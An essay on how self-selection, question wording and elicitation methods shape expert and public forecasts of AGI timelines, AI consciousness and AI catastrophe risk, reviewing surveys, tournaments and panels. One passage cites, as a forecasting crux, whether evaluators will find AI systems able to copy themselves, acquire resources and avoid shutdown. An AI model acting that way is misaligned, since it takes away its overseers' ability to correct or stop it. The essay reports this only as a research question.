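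AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* gives several reasons why predictions of early dates get more publicity. People who expect human-level AI within ten years feel more urgency to write about it than people who expect it in a century, and publishers prefer alarming books. People also tend to state opinions that they think others don't share, which favours both very early and very late dates.

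People who collect predictions can add to the problem. Ray Kurzweil and Mitch Kapor bet on whether, by 2029, a computer would pass the Turing test, which requires a machine to pass for a human in conversation. One collection included Kurzweil's prediction that a computer would pass, but not Kapor's that none would. A careful collector can correct that kind of mistake, but other omissions can't be detected from the published record. AI Impacts imagines ten people who each write a book about the year 2050 and each expect human-level AI in a different decade of this century. Those who expect it before 2050 will mention it, and the others will have no reason to.

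Surveys should be less affected by this, because answering is easy, usually anonymous, and doesn't require having something surprising to say. AI Impacts therefore compared surveys with public statements and found that the median date in the statements was earlier, by less than a decade on a very rough estimate. That estimate is old, and the gap may have changed since. In October 2026 the investor Nathan Benaich's annual *State of AI Report* predicted "AGI 2027", 23 years before the Forecasting Research Institute panel's median. But as Lee points out, the report did not define AGI, so it is hard to say how much the two forecasts disagree.

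## Surveys about AI consciousness

Thousands of people publish research on AI, but very few study AI consciousness for a living. A survey on the subject can sample these specialists, who may have entered the field because they already took AI consciousness seriously, or a much larger group of people who have barely thought about it.

### A survey of people who study digital minds

Caviola and Saad wanted well-informed answers more than a representative sample. In February and March 2025, they recruited their 67 participants through digital minds research groups, academic networks, AI organisations and professional contacts, and by writing to people who had published on consciousness and AI welfare. The median participant took 68 minutes to finish the survey, a length that may have deterred people who consider the subject silly.

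Digital minds could include computer simulations of brains as well as chatbots. Participants were told to consider only minds whose lives could go about as well or as badly as a typical human's, so a program that could feel only slight, brief discomfort would not count.

The median participant gave a 90% chance that digital minds are possible in principle and a 73% chance that someone will eventually create one. Eight of the 66 who answered the second question put the chance below 50%. The median probability that digital minds would exist by a given year rose from 4.5% for 2025 to 20% for 2030 and 40% for 2040. It reached 50% for 2050 and 65% for the end of the range, 2100. In PRISM's podcast interview *A Future with Digital Minds?*, Caviola said the estimates surprised him a little and that his own were perhaps slightly lower.

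Self-selection could have lowered the estimates as well as raised them. The obstacle participants mentioned most often was a catastrophe, such as human extinction, before anyone creates a digital mind. Someone who gives digital minds a 60% chance by 2100 if no catastrophe comes first, and sees a 30% chance that one does, should answer 42% (0.7 × 0.6). Many participants had connections to AI safety, and people who worry about AI are more likely to lower their estimates substantially for this reason.

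Several participants also based their answers on when they expected human-level AI. The median chance they gave to digital minds arriving before human-level AI was only 27.5%. Any bias in their forecasts of human-level AI therefore probably carries over into their forecasts of conscious AI. Their answers were also not fully independent of other experts' work, since one participant started from a published figure of 0.1% for 2030, which two philosophers had given as a deliberately cautious lower bound.

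### What participants expected their colleagues to say

Caviola and Saad also asked participants to guess the median answer of their own group for 2040, and accurate guesses helped determine their pay.

| Group | Participants | Median for 2040 | Average guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital minds researchers | 18 | 50.5% | 42% |
| AI research and policy experts | 18 | 50% | 32% |
| Philosophers and other academics | 20 | 35% | 33% |
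| Professional forecasters | 7 | 15% | 30% |
| No specific expertise | 4 | 31.5% | 32% |

The digital minds researchers gave higher estimates than the other academics, as entry selection would predict, but good arguments for digital minds would also raise the estimates of people who study the subject. The AI experts' median was just as high, which is more surprising because most of them presumably chose AI for other reasons. Perhaps they had heard the same arguments, or perhaps the recruiters' contacts led mainly to AI experts who were already interested in digital minds. The forecasters' median is one person's answer, the fourth of seven, so any correction that uses these medians has to allow for the small group sizes.

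The AI experts guessed 18 percentage points too low, a difference that chance would rarely produce. Caviola and Saad suggest several explanations. The AI experts may have thought they knew something their colleagues didn't, or that their colleagues were too cautious. Social or professional pressure may keep some quiet about early dates, making the view seem rarer than it is. Or the survey may have attracted people who expect digital minds early, and the participants didn't allow for this when they guessed.

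If the last explanation is right, the guess of 32% could be a better estimate of what AI experts in general think than the 50% the survey found. But there is little sign that participants knew what each group thought. The average guess for every group except digital minds researchers was between 30% and 33%, although the actual medians ranged from 15% to 50%. Participants may have had one figure in mind for what a reasonable expert would say, in which case their guesses for philosophers and other academics were accurate largely by luck.

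A few participants considered who would take part. One expected self-selection to raise the digital minds researchers' estimates, and another thought less sceptical social scientists would be more likely to respond.

### Why one survey can't separate the explanations

Caviola and Saad couldn't tell whether selection, echo chambers or good arguments explained their participants' views, because they surveyed each person only once and nobody had systematically tracked experts' views on the subject before.

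Experts may find it hard to say what changed their minds. Will Millership, a host of the PRISM podcast, told Caviola that the more he works in the field, the more convincing he finds the idea that the right computations, or enough complexity, would produce consciousness. He had also attended a conference in Crete with many illusionists, who think that consciousness as people usually imagine it is an illusion, and came home thinking about some of their ideas. Their arguments may have influenced him, but so may the several days he spent with them.

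Caviola hopes to repeat the survey and look for trends, but the field may have many new members by then. Digital Minds Newsletter's *Functional emotions and the Pope's encyclical on AI* reported in June 2026 that Longview Philanthropy, a funder, was offering fellowships to people who want to move into digital minds research. Newcomers can shift the median even if no one changes their view, so Caviola and Saad would also need to question the original participants again.

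### AI researchers and the public

Dreksler and colleagues recruited AI researchers in a way that should have reduced self-selection by interest in the topic. In May 2024, they emailed a random selection of people who had published at leading AI venues. The invitation said the survey was about AI but didn't mention subjective experience. Of the 9,407 people who received it, 582 (6.2%) answered at least the first question, and 502 finished. Such a low response rate leaves room for other biases. A sceptic could also have opened the survey, seen that it began by asking what consciousness requires, and left without being counted.

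The public sample came from a paid survey platform. The analysis covered 825 of the 838 US adults recruited, and 12 of the other 13 were excluded for failing an attention check. People on such a platform may differ from other Americans in some ways, but hardly anyone joins one because of their views on AI consciousness.

For the forecasting question, some respondents estimated the probability for a given year, and the others estimated the year for a given probability. In a separate question, respondents estimated how likely it was that AI would never have subjective experience. The table gives the medians.

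| Question | AI researchers | US public |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that AI had subjective experience in 2024 | 1% | 5% |
| Chance by 2034 | 25% | 30% |
| Chance by 2100 | 70% | 60% |
| Year when the chance reaches 10% | 2030 | 2030 |
| Year when the chance reaches 50% | 2050 | 2050 |
| Year when the chance reaches 90% | 2100 | 2075 |
| Chance that it never happens | 10% | 25% |

Caviola, who worked on both surveys, argued on the PRISM podcast that these results give some support to the specialists' estimates. Dreksler and colleagues recruited their AI researchers differently but got very similar answers. Both the researchers and the specialists gave a 50% chance by 2050.

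However, the specialists had to leave out minds with much less capacity for welfare than a human, whereas the AI researchers could count any AI with subjective experience. Caviola is fairly sure that the specialists' estimates would have been higher under a looser standard. If so, the two groups' views differ even though their estimates match. Two other differences between the surveys would have raised the specialists' estimates, because the specialists could count brain simulations and had seen almost another year of AI progress.

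The comparison also looks less reassuring for 2040. Dreksler and colleagues didn't ask about that year, but a straight line between their AI researchers' answers for earlier and later dates gives about 30%, whichever version of the question is used. The AI experts in Caviola and Saad's survey gave 50% and guessed that their colleagues would say 32%. This is roughly what we would expect if the survey had reached AI experts who were unusually confident about digital minds but had a fairly good idea of what the rest of their profession thought. The 20-point gap is hard to dismiss, even though the 30% estimate is rough and some of Caviola and Saad's AI experts worked on policy rather than technical research.

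Dreksler and colleagues combined both versions of the question and found no significant difference between the dates by which AI researchers and the public expected a 50% chance of conscious AI. This is better evidence that working in AI doesn't, on balance, make people expect conscious AI much sooner. But most AI researchers don't specialise in consciousness, so it provides little evidence about how people come to study digital minds.

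The similarity between the dates given by AI researchers and the public also doesn't show that selection and learning have no effect on the researchers, since the two effects could cancel out. People who expect a lot from machines may be more likely to go into AI, and then find a fluent chatbot less impressive once they know how it works. There is some evidence that the two groups have different reasons for their dates. Most of the public thought that an AI would need subjective experience to work as a therapist or a judge, or to write complex books. There was no ability on the list that most of the AI researchers thought required it.

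The question format may also partly explain why both groups' median date was 2050. It is a round number, and people who had to name a year couldn't answer "never". In that version, the public's median year for a 90% chance was 2075, even though the median member of the public gave a 25% chance that AI would never have subjective experience. Someone who believes that can't consistently give a 90% chance by any date. The AI researchers' answers for 2100 were 70% in one version and 90% in the other. Opinions within each group also varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 35 percentage points for 2100, so the matching medians don't mean that a typical researcher and a typical member of the public would agree.

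### Other surveys

Members of the public seem far more sceptical when a survey asks whether conscious AI is possible at all. Caviola and Saad cite two studies from 2025. In the one by Ladak and Caviola, about 25% of people thought that AI could one day have "real feelings", 44% thought it impossible and 31% were unsure. In the one by Anthis and colleagues, 38% thought that AI sentience was possible and 24% thought it impossible. These results are hard to reconcile with a median forecast of 60% by 2100.

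This may partly be because asking for a date or a probability suggests that the event is a serious prospect. The wording also matters. Dreksler and colleagues defined subjective experience to include seeing and hearing as well as pleasure and pain, and warn that people may be more sceptical when a question emphasises pleasure and pain. The public is therefore a poor benchmark for specialists, because it either roughly agrees or strongly disagrees with them depending on the question.

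Ladak and Caviola also asked people to imagine that all the relevant experts were certain that some very humanlike AI systems had subjective experience. Most still doubted that the systems would have much of it. Some may have had good reasons, but if even unanimous experts wouldn't persuade most people, their answers probably reflect what they already believed.

Self-selection can bias surveys of the public as much as surveys of experts. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, 2026) compared 2025 survey responses from 76 people who work in AI research or industry and 212 members of the public. Participants were recruited through university email lists, social media, Reddit and a website where people exchange survey responses, and were asked to pass the survey on. About half of all respondents strongly rejected the idea that AI can think or be conscious, now or in future. But 83% of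 the public respondents viewed AI's overall effect on society negatively, and 56% saw no net benefit from AI in any of the areas listed, including healthcare and research. People who dislike AI may have been especially keen to answer and to send the link to like-minded friends. Some of the public respondents were also close to the subject, since 30% worked in other parts of the technology industry.

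The same survey suggests that people can reject conscious AI without being certain about its consequences. Of the AI practitioners, 42% strongly rejected the claim that AI will ever need protections like human rights, 17% rejected it less strongly, 21% were neutral, and the rest, about a fifth, agreed.

Scientists who study consciousness would be a more natural group to ask. Francken and colleagues surveyed them in a study published in 2022, before ChatGPT came out. According to Dreksler and colleagues, the result fits the general pattern, in which experts think conscious AI is unlikely now but possible later. The 2020 PhilPapers survey also fits it, since very few of the philosophers thought any AI of the time was conscious. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) concludes from the philosophers' and AI researchers' answers that people should be sceptical about present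 systems and uncertain about future ones. But neither survey is recent enough to provide much evidence about the systems of late 2026. Dreksler and colleagues recommend surveying neuroscientists and philosophers of mind next, because these experts know theories of consciousness that AI researchers may not.

### Asking about theories and AI systems separately

*Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model*, published in January 2026, calculates the probability that AI is conscious from experts' answers to narrower questions, instead of asking anyone to estimate it directly. Thirteen experts, mainly in the philosophy of mind and cognitive science, rated the plausibility of 13 theories and informal perspectives on consciousness. Global workspace theory, for example, holds that consciousness involves a central store that makes selected information available to many specialised processes.

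In a second survey, 16 experts on what AI systems can do judged whether 2024 language models had particular properties, such as internal representations of themselves. The researchers who built the model decided how strongly each property counts for or against consciousness under each theory. The model calculates a probability of consciousness under each theory, then averages the results, giving more weight to the theories the first group found plausible.

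This division of labour should limit the effect of self-selection. An AI expert who is convinced that chatbots are conscious can't report that view directly, and would have to skew dozens of answers about memory, planning and attention to change the result much. The recruiters also looked for experts on minds or AI capabilities, rather than on digital minds specifically.

Selection could still affect the ratings of the theories. The recruiters approached about 30 experts, of whom 13 took part. Someone who likes the idea of conscious machines may favour theories that allow them. In this case, the ratings made almost no difference. The result for the language models was 8% with either the experts' weights or equal weights.

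A different group of raters could have changed the result a lot. The median probability was 57% under the view that consciousness goes with complex cognition, but 2% under the view that it goes with similarity to living organisms. Someone who gave each view half the weight would get about 30% from the same evidence about AI. *Digital Consciousness Model results and key takeaways*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, states that large changes in the weights would change the results significantly.

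Prior beliefs can also affect the answers to the questions about AI systems. One question is whether a system systematically prefers certain activities. A chatbot may always choose poetry over spreadsheets, but whether this counts as a preference depends on how one defines a preference. Finally, the model's builders, who are themselves specialists in the subject, chose the theories, the properties and the strength of the links between them.

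They warn against concluding that language models have an 8% chance of being conscious, because the figure depends heavily on the arbitrary prior of one in six. They have more confidence in the direction and strength of the evidence. The fall from one in six to 8% multiplies the odds by about 0.43 (from 1:5 to about 1:11.5). The same multiplier would move a reader who started at 50% to about 30%, though this is approximate because the model doesn't use Bayes' rule to combine the theories. Readers can thus apply the experts' evidence to their own priors, which an ordinary survey of credences doesn't allow. The Economist used the model in August 2026 with newer data.

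### Why accuracy scores can't correct these forecasts

Researchers usually check whether a group is too optimistic by scoring its forecasts. A common score squares the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better.

Suppose a panel meets in 2040 to decide whether any digital mind exists. If the panel says yes, the digital minds researchers' median of 50.5% gets a Brier score of 0.25 and the forecasters' 15% gets 0.72, where lower is better. If it says no, the researchers get 0.26 and the forecasters 0.02. These scores would measure only agreement with the panel, whose members would have chosen their field, and perhaps their view, in the same way as today's experts.

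The panel would have no decisive test for AI consciousness, and the philosopher David Chalmers argues that the current evidence on both sides is weak, as the Digital Minds Newsletter reports. People may therefore rely on their impressions. The biologist Richard Dawkins declared the chatbot Claude conscious after talking to it for three days, and the neuroscientist Anil Seth replied that Dawkins was very likely wrong.

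The lack of feedback also makes changes of opinion hard to interpret. One of Caviola and Saad's participants noted that before today's language models, people expected digital minds to come before human-level AI, but now expect the opposite. They may have learned that machines can do more without consciousness than they had thought, or they may just have raised their standards for calling a machine conscious.

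Participants' guesses about their colleagues' answers can be checked for accuracy, so Caviola and Saad tested whether better guessers also had different views about digital minds. Four of about 50 correlations were statistically significant, compared with the two or three expected by chance, and none remained significant after correcting for the number of tests. Even a stronger result would have been difficult to use, because someone can guess colleagues' answers well just by knowing who is likely to take the survey.

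Researchers can test some of the beliefs behind a consciousness forecast more directly than the forecast itself. If a participant expects digital minds by 2040 because she expects human-level AI by 2030, they can check in 2030 whether that part of her reasoning was right.

Claims about how AI systems work can also be checked. Astral Codex Ten's *The New AI Consciousness Paper* quotes a review that found no conscious AI systems but "no obvious technical barriers" to building ones with the properties that several theories associate with consciousness. Researchers can check later systems for those properties. In 2026, Anthropic researchers reported a structure resembling a global workspace in a language model. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), neuroscientists who helped develop global workspace theory, agreed in a commentary that the model approximates the functional architecture of conscious processing.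 Forecasters who had predicted this finding deserve some credit.

Dehaene and Naccache still urged caution about comparing the model with a human mind, partly because the model has no body and no lasting memory of events. *Qualiaphobic artificial neural networks (and why to build them)* (2026) notes that debates about workspaces in language models have turned into debates about whether researchers stretched the theory to make it fit. It adds that surprising findings about how language models work often don't hold in newer models, so even a correct prediction about one system may be weak evidence about the next.

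Public attitudes are easier to measure. Caviola and Saad asked forecasters several questions about them, such as what share of people would believe in digital minds within ten years of the first one's creation, but nobody can score these forecasts without knowing when the first digital mind was created. Asking forecasters what Americans will tell a pollster in 2030 would avoid this problem. The pollster would have to keep the wording fixed, because the questions about "real feelings" and "sentience" produced answers 13 points apart.

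## Structured elicitation and debates between experts and forecasters

Most of the surveys described so far asked each person for an opinion and then combined the answers. In structured elicitation, participants also see one another's estimates, exchange reasons and revise, so experts can correct one another's mistakes. If outsiders take part too, the process can show whether the specialists' arguments persuade people who didn't choose the field.

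### Delphi, IDEA and SHELF

Norman Dalkey, Olaf Helmer and their colleagues developed the best-known procedure, the Delphi method, in the early 1950s at RAND, a research organisation that worked for the US Air Force. Each member of a panel first answers a questionnaire alone. A coordinator then tells everyone the median and spread of the answers, without names. In the next round, members can keep or change their estimates. The coordinator usually asks those far from the median for their reasons and passes these on, also anonymously. The rounds continue until the answers settle. Because the estimates are anonymous, members can contradict more senior experts and change their own minds without embarrassment.

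In an early trial, which Dalkey and Helmer published in 1963, seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs it would take to cut American munitions production by a given amount. Their first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000. After five questionnaires, the range was 167 to 360, but nobody knows whether it included the right answer.

The IDEA protocol takes its name from its steps: investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate. Participants privately give a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value and a best guess. They then see the group's anonymous answers and discuss them with a facilitator, whereas Delphi panels normally have no open discussion. Everyone then privately makes a second estimate, and the coordinator averages these. The participants don't have to agree. The discussion is partly meant to catch misunderstandings, since two people who give different dates for human-level AI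 may just be imagining different machines.

In SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, a small group of experts reads a shared dossier of evidence, and each member privately states a range of probabilities. After a discussion, the group has to agree on what a rational, impartial observer would believe after hearing everything they said. SHELF therefore combines the experts' views by negotiation, whereas IDEA combines them arithmetically. The agreed answer can still take into account only what the participants bring up.

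There is reasonable evidence that Delphi improves accuracy. In a 1999 review, Gene Rowe and George Wright found that Delphi panels beat a simple average of estimates from people who had not interacted in 12 studies, did worse in two and tied in two. Many of these experiments used students and questions with known answers, such as facts from an almanac. On such questions, a panel becomes more accurate if the members who know less change their answers more than those who know more. It is less obvious that anyone on a panel about conscious AI would know the answer.

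In 2018, Victoria Hemming and colleagues tested IDEA by asking 76 people to forecast 14 future events on the Great Barrier Reef and comparing the forecasts with what happened. Discussion improved both individual and group estimates, and the group averages almost always beat individuals. Researchers have tested the accuracy of SHELF much less, perhaps because people tend to use it where data are missing.

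### Why feedback doesn't correct the invitation list

Suppose five AI researchers on a panel put the chance of human-level AI by 2040 at 40%, 50%, 60%, 70% and 80%. In each later round, everyone moves halfway towards the panel's median. Five economists on a separate panel start at 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% and move towards their own median in the same way.

| Round | AI researchers' range | AI researchers' median | Economists' range | Economists' median |
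|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40–80% | 60% | 10–50% | 30% |
| 2 | 50–70% | 60% | 20–40% | 30% |
| 3 | 55–65% | 60% | 25–35% | 30% |

The median of all ten original answers is 45%, and neither panel has moved closer to it. A reader who saw only the AI researchers' final range might mistake it for precision. The two panels' answers overlapped at first but no longer do, so feedback has made the disciplines look more divided than they were.

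Real panels exchange reasons as well as numbers, and a good reason can change the median forecast. In another experiment, Rowe and Wright found that people who received reasons changed their forecasts less than people who received only statistics, but that their changes tended to improve accuracy. However, a panel can share only the reasons its members have. If everyone who watched an AI program fail at arithmetic stayed in chemistry, nobody on a panel of AI researchers is likely to mention that failure.

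### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

An obvious remedy for self-selection is to invite outsiders too. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought experts and superforecasters together to estimate the chances of various disasters, including human extinction. Its *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* summarises the results.

The tournament had 169 participants, 89 of them superforecasters and 80 experts. The institute advertised for experts through research laboratories, university departments, organisations working on existential risk, blogs and Twitter. Two analysts then judged the applicants' expertise from their publications and work history, and a third settled disagreements. Of the experts, 32 specialised in AI. The experts had selected themselves twice, by choosing their field and then by applying. About 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters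 had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about AI.

Participants first made forecasts alone. They then worked in teams made up only of experts or only of superforecasters, and later in mixed teams, where each side could try to persuade the other. Finally, the mixed teams read summaries of other teams' arguments and revised their forecasts one last time.

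In 2022, the institute could not pay participants for the accuracy of their forecasts about 2100. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had argued in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary tournaments are poorly suited to such questions, because feedback comes slowly and good short-term proxies are hard to find. The institute therefore offered bonuses for writing persuasive explanations and for accurately predicting other participants' forecasts. It also asked dozens of questions about the near future.

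The table gives the final median forecasts. A catastrophe here means that at least 10% of people die within five years. In the rows about AI, the experts are the AI specialists.

| Event by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2.1% |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |

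Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that after four months of discussion, neither the experts nor the superforecasters had materially changed the other group's views. The experts' odds of extinction caused by AI were still about eight times the superforecasters'.

People who were very worried about AI also overestimated how worried the other participants were. The AI experts in Caviola and Saad's survey made the opposite mistake about digital minds. People who mostly discuss AI risk with others who share their concern might well come to think the concern is common. The participants who best predicted others' forecasts gave lower estimates of every risk, though this doesn't show that they were right.

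Very small probabilities are also hard to elicit. In a related survey of the public, estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower when people answered in odds, such as one in 10 million, than when they answered in percentages. An institute staff member thought this would affect the tournament's participants less, since most experts had already considered the risk and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That seems right, but even a much weaker effect could be larger than the eightfold gap between the groups. The 3% and 0.38% estimates are therefore better evidence that the groups disagree than of how likely extinction is.

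### Pairing worried experts with sceptics

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a smaller study to find out what was behind the disagreement. It recruited 22 people because they disagreed about the danger, according to *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*. The concerned participants were all specialists, and the sceptics were mostly superforecasters. The concerned group's median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 (extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers) was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%.

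The participants each spent roughly 25 to 100 hours on the project. They exchanged arguments and looked for cruxes, defined in this study as questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their minds about the longer-term risk. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025) reports that the two sides again failed to persuade each other, although they agreed on some cruxes.

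One of the best cruxes was whether an independent evaluator would find by 2030 that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The participants' answers implied that learning the result would close only about one percentage point of the 20-point gap between the groups. So most of the disagreement about 2100 did not come from different expectations about the next few years.

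An example with invented numbers shows why even a dramatic result might not help much. Suppose a concerned expert at 20% would go to 26% if the evaluator found these abilities and to 18% if it didn't, while a sceptic at 0.12% would go to 0.75% or 0.05% respectively. Finding the abilities would raise the sceptic's forecast about sixfold, but the gap between the two forecasts would grow from about 20 percentage points to 25. If the evaluator found nothing, the gap would shrink to 18 points. The ratio of their odds would move the opposite way. The expert's odds start at about 208 times the sceptic's, and that ratio would fall to about 46 if the evaluator found the abilities and rise to about 440 if it didn't. How much of a disagreement a crux explains therefore depends partly on how one measures disagreement.

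The two groups mostly agreed about transformative AI itself. Both gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive fields by 2100. They were also much closer when asked about a wider range of harms over the next thousand years, including very low well-being and a large fall in population. The concerned group gave such outcomes a 40% chance and the sceptics 30%. The sceptics evidently accepted that advanced AI was possible and could do harm, but mainly doubted that it could destroy humanity within a century.

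### Why neither side moved

Some participants in the tournament blamed its format. One, commenting on the announcement, recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single forecast and often waiting more than a week for replies, by which time they no longer clearly remembered their reasons. Their dozen or so teammates were mostly anonymous. Another participant had enjoyed many conversations that changed people's minds, but perhaps never one in a comment thread. These complaints are believable, but weak engagement was probably not the main problem, because few of the most active participants changed their minds either. The follow-up study demanded far more of its participants and had much the same result.

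Dropouts may have made the experts' final estimates less representative. About 51% of the experts left the tournament early, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. A commenter suggested that the experts who remained were unusually open to strange ideas, because spending months debating the end of the world is a less common choice for a biologist than for someone who already enters forecasting tournaments. The commenter proposed testing this by giving everyone a personality test and adding a third group of academics from unrelated fields. Both would be worth doing, because nobody knows whether openness explains any of the gap between the experts' and superforecasters' estimates.

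Karger and colleagues put more emphasis on incentives. They suggest that people looked for evidence that confirmed their views because embarrassing feedback was decades away. They note that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the near future. However, sincere believers would do the same if they expected AI to be fairly safe until it became more capable than people. Distant deadlines also protect complacent forecasters as much as alarmed ones. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups were about equally accurate overall on the near-term questions resolved by mid-2025, so those results don't settle which group reasons better.

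In the follow-up, the groups also started from different comparisons. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly and that killing everyone is very difficult, so they gave little weight to arguments with many steps. The concerned participants thought of the large mammals that disappeared after humans arrived. Both groups relied on history for their base rates (how often similar things have happened before), but they disagreed about which past events resemble the arrival of advanced AI. More facts about those events are unlikely to settle that disagreement.

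Different priors could explain the lack of movement without anyone reasoning badly, because seeing the same evidence need not close a gap in log-odds. But reasonable people should also treat one another's opinions as evidence, unless they have grounds for distrust. Both sides may have had such grounds, since the superforecasters could suspect that the experts entered their field because they were worried, and the experts could think the superforecasters knew too little about AI.

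Participants who gave higher estimates of AI risk also tended to give higher estimates of the risks from nuclear weapons and engineered diseases. This suggests that the priors did not come only from knowledge of AI, because learning how neural networks work should not raise anyone's estimate of nuclear risk. A generally pessimistic outlook could explain all three estimates, and it might have led some of these people to study existential risk. They might also have concluded, perhaps correctly, that governments handle new dangers badly, which would matter for each of these risks.

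The tournament was also a rough test of the learning effect. If the experts had become worried mainly because of arguments they met in their work, superforecasters who spent months with those arguments should have moved towards the experts' view. They barely did, which suggests that the arguments explain less of the gap than prior belief does. This is only moderate evidence, because experts may know things that are hard to explain to outsiders. The superforecasters may also have been too stubborn, and forecasters who are easily persuaded by such arguments may already have left to work on AI. Still, anyone who attributes most of the experts' extra worry to learning has to explain why so little of it could be passed on.

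### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The institute's newer project surveys the same people repeatedly, usually every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes a panel of 339 experts, made up of 76 computer scientists, 76 people from AI companies, 68 economists and 119 people who work on policy or at think tanks. The institute chose the experts largely for their standing, such as a professorship at a leading university or a job at a major AI company. It also surveys 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. Most of the members of the public had been especially engaged in earlier research, and the institute weights their answers to match the US population.

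Recruiting this way should reduce the bias that comes from advertising for people interested in existential risk. It can't remove entry selection, since the computer scientists still chose computer science, and people could decline the invitation. The mix of professions also affects any average for "experts" on this panel, because economists and policy specialists get more than half the weight.

The next table combines results from spring 2026 in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) and *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). The impact scale, devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, ranks technologies by their effect on society, with credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. The row on impact gives means, the row on the next 20 years gives the share of each group that agreed, and the other rows give medians.

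| Question | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's impact by 2040 | 8.06 | 7.89 | 7.25 |
| Year of AGI, if it comes before 2100 | 2050 | 2047 | not reported |
| Year AI can do eight-hour software tasks with 80% success | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| Chance by 2050 of an AI-driven event that kills 50 people or does $100 billion in damage | 62% | 70% | 35% |
| AI's effect on the US over 20 years will be positive | 57.5% | 69.8% | 42.0% |

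On most of these questions, the superforecasters are closer to the experts than to the public, and expect slightly faster progress than the experts. If entry selection had made this panel's experts expect AI progress much too early, the superforecasters should have given later dates. The result doesn't rule out this bias among AI researchers in particular, because the panel's economists and policy specialists may have made the experts' median later. The superforecasters also gave their forecasts after several years of watching AI improve faster than they had expected.

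The median date of 2050 for AGI assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, to which the median expert gave only an 80% chance. Someone with the median answers would therefore put the chance of AGI at 40% by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5) and 60% by 2065 (0.8 × 0.75), reaching 50% in about 2057. The institute also defined AGI's arrival as the point when more than half the panel agrees that it exists, so a panellist could give a late date because she expects her colleagues to be slow to admit it.

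Nine months earlier, the institute had asked the same people about AI's impact by 2040. Among those who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, while the public's rose only from 7.18 to 7.25. The gap between experts and superforecasters fell by about half, from 0.36 to 0.17. New respondents can't explain this change, because the comparison follows the same individuals, but people who dropped out might have answered differently.

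The superforecasters moved towards the experts without a debate, whereas four months of organised persuasion in 2022 had achieved little. The questions were different, and it is easier to change one's mind about AI's importance than about human extinction. But forecasters may well find a new AI system more persuasive than an expert's prediction of one, which would be sensible if they suspected that the expert had believed the prediction all along.

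Recruitment may matter more than debate for estimates of catastrophe. In 2022, the tournament's AI specialists gave a 12% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2100. The newer panel's experts gave 5% in 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). Both questions concerned the death of at least 10% of people within five years. AI became far more capable between the two surveys, which might have been expected to raise the estimate. The simplest explanation for the drop is that the institute asked different people, though some experts may have become less worried as they saw how companies and governments responded.

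Much of the newer panel's uncertainty about catastrophe is about how fast AI will improve. The median expert puts the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if progress by 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. If self-selection favored experts who overestimate the chance of rapid progress, it would raise the panel's overall estimate of the danger, even if the estimates for each scenario were unbiased.

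*Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* points out that even the slow scenario assumed contested advances, such as a capable household robot, which forecasters on another site did not expect until 2032. Anyone who expected less progress by 2030 had no suitable option. The post's main criticism is that the institute asked what share of the panel would eventually choose each scenario as the closest to reality, but reported the answers as the probability of each scenario. Someone certain that 60% of panellists would choose slow progress and 40% rapid progress would answer 40% for the rapid scenario, while giving it no chance of winning the vote. Comments on *Introducing LEAP* record that the institute revised its report after this criticism.

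Experts also seem to expect the speed of AI progress to matter more than superforecasters and the public do. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that, in the summer of 2026, the median expert expected tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to kill 1.65 million people in 2050 if progress is slow and 500,000 if it is rapid. Superforecasters and the public expected a smaller difference. Entry selection could produce this result, because people who think AI can solve important problems have a good reason to work on it. But experts may also know more about what AI could do for medicine. The sceptical forecasters pointed to poverty and weak health systems, about which AI experts have no special knowledge.

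In September 2026, the institute also began publishing forecasts from AI models. The median of four leading models put the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2050 at 6%, compared with 2% for the human experts, who had answered a similar question a few months earlier. The models learned from published writing, which over-represents people who expect AI to transform society, so their forecasts may still reflect self-selection even though the models never chose a career.

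## Track records of specialists and outsiders

If optimists are more likely to go into AI, and what they learn there doesn't correct their optimism, AI researchers should have a history of expecting progress too soon. We can't check their forecasts for 2050 yet, but we can check many of those they made for the past few years. If most of the errors were in expecting progress too late, it would be harder to justify adjusting their current forecasts to later dates.

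### Tetlock's political experts

In the best-known study of expert forecasting, which began in the 1980s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock recruited 284 people whose work included commenting or giving advice on political and economic trends. By 2003 he had collected 82,361 forecasts, as Tschoegl and Armstrong (2007) report in *Review of Philip E. Tetlock, Expert political judgment*. Most questions had three possible answers. For example, an expert might have to say how likely a government was to lose, hold or gain ground at the next election.

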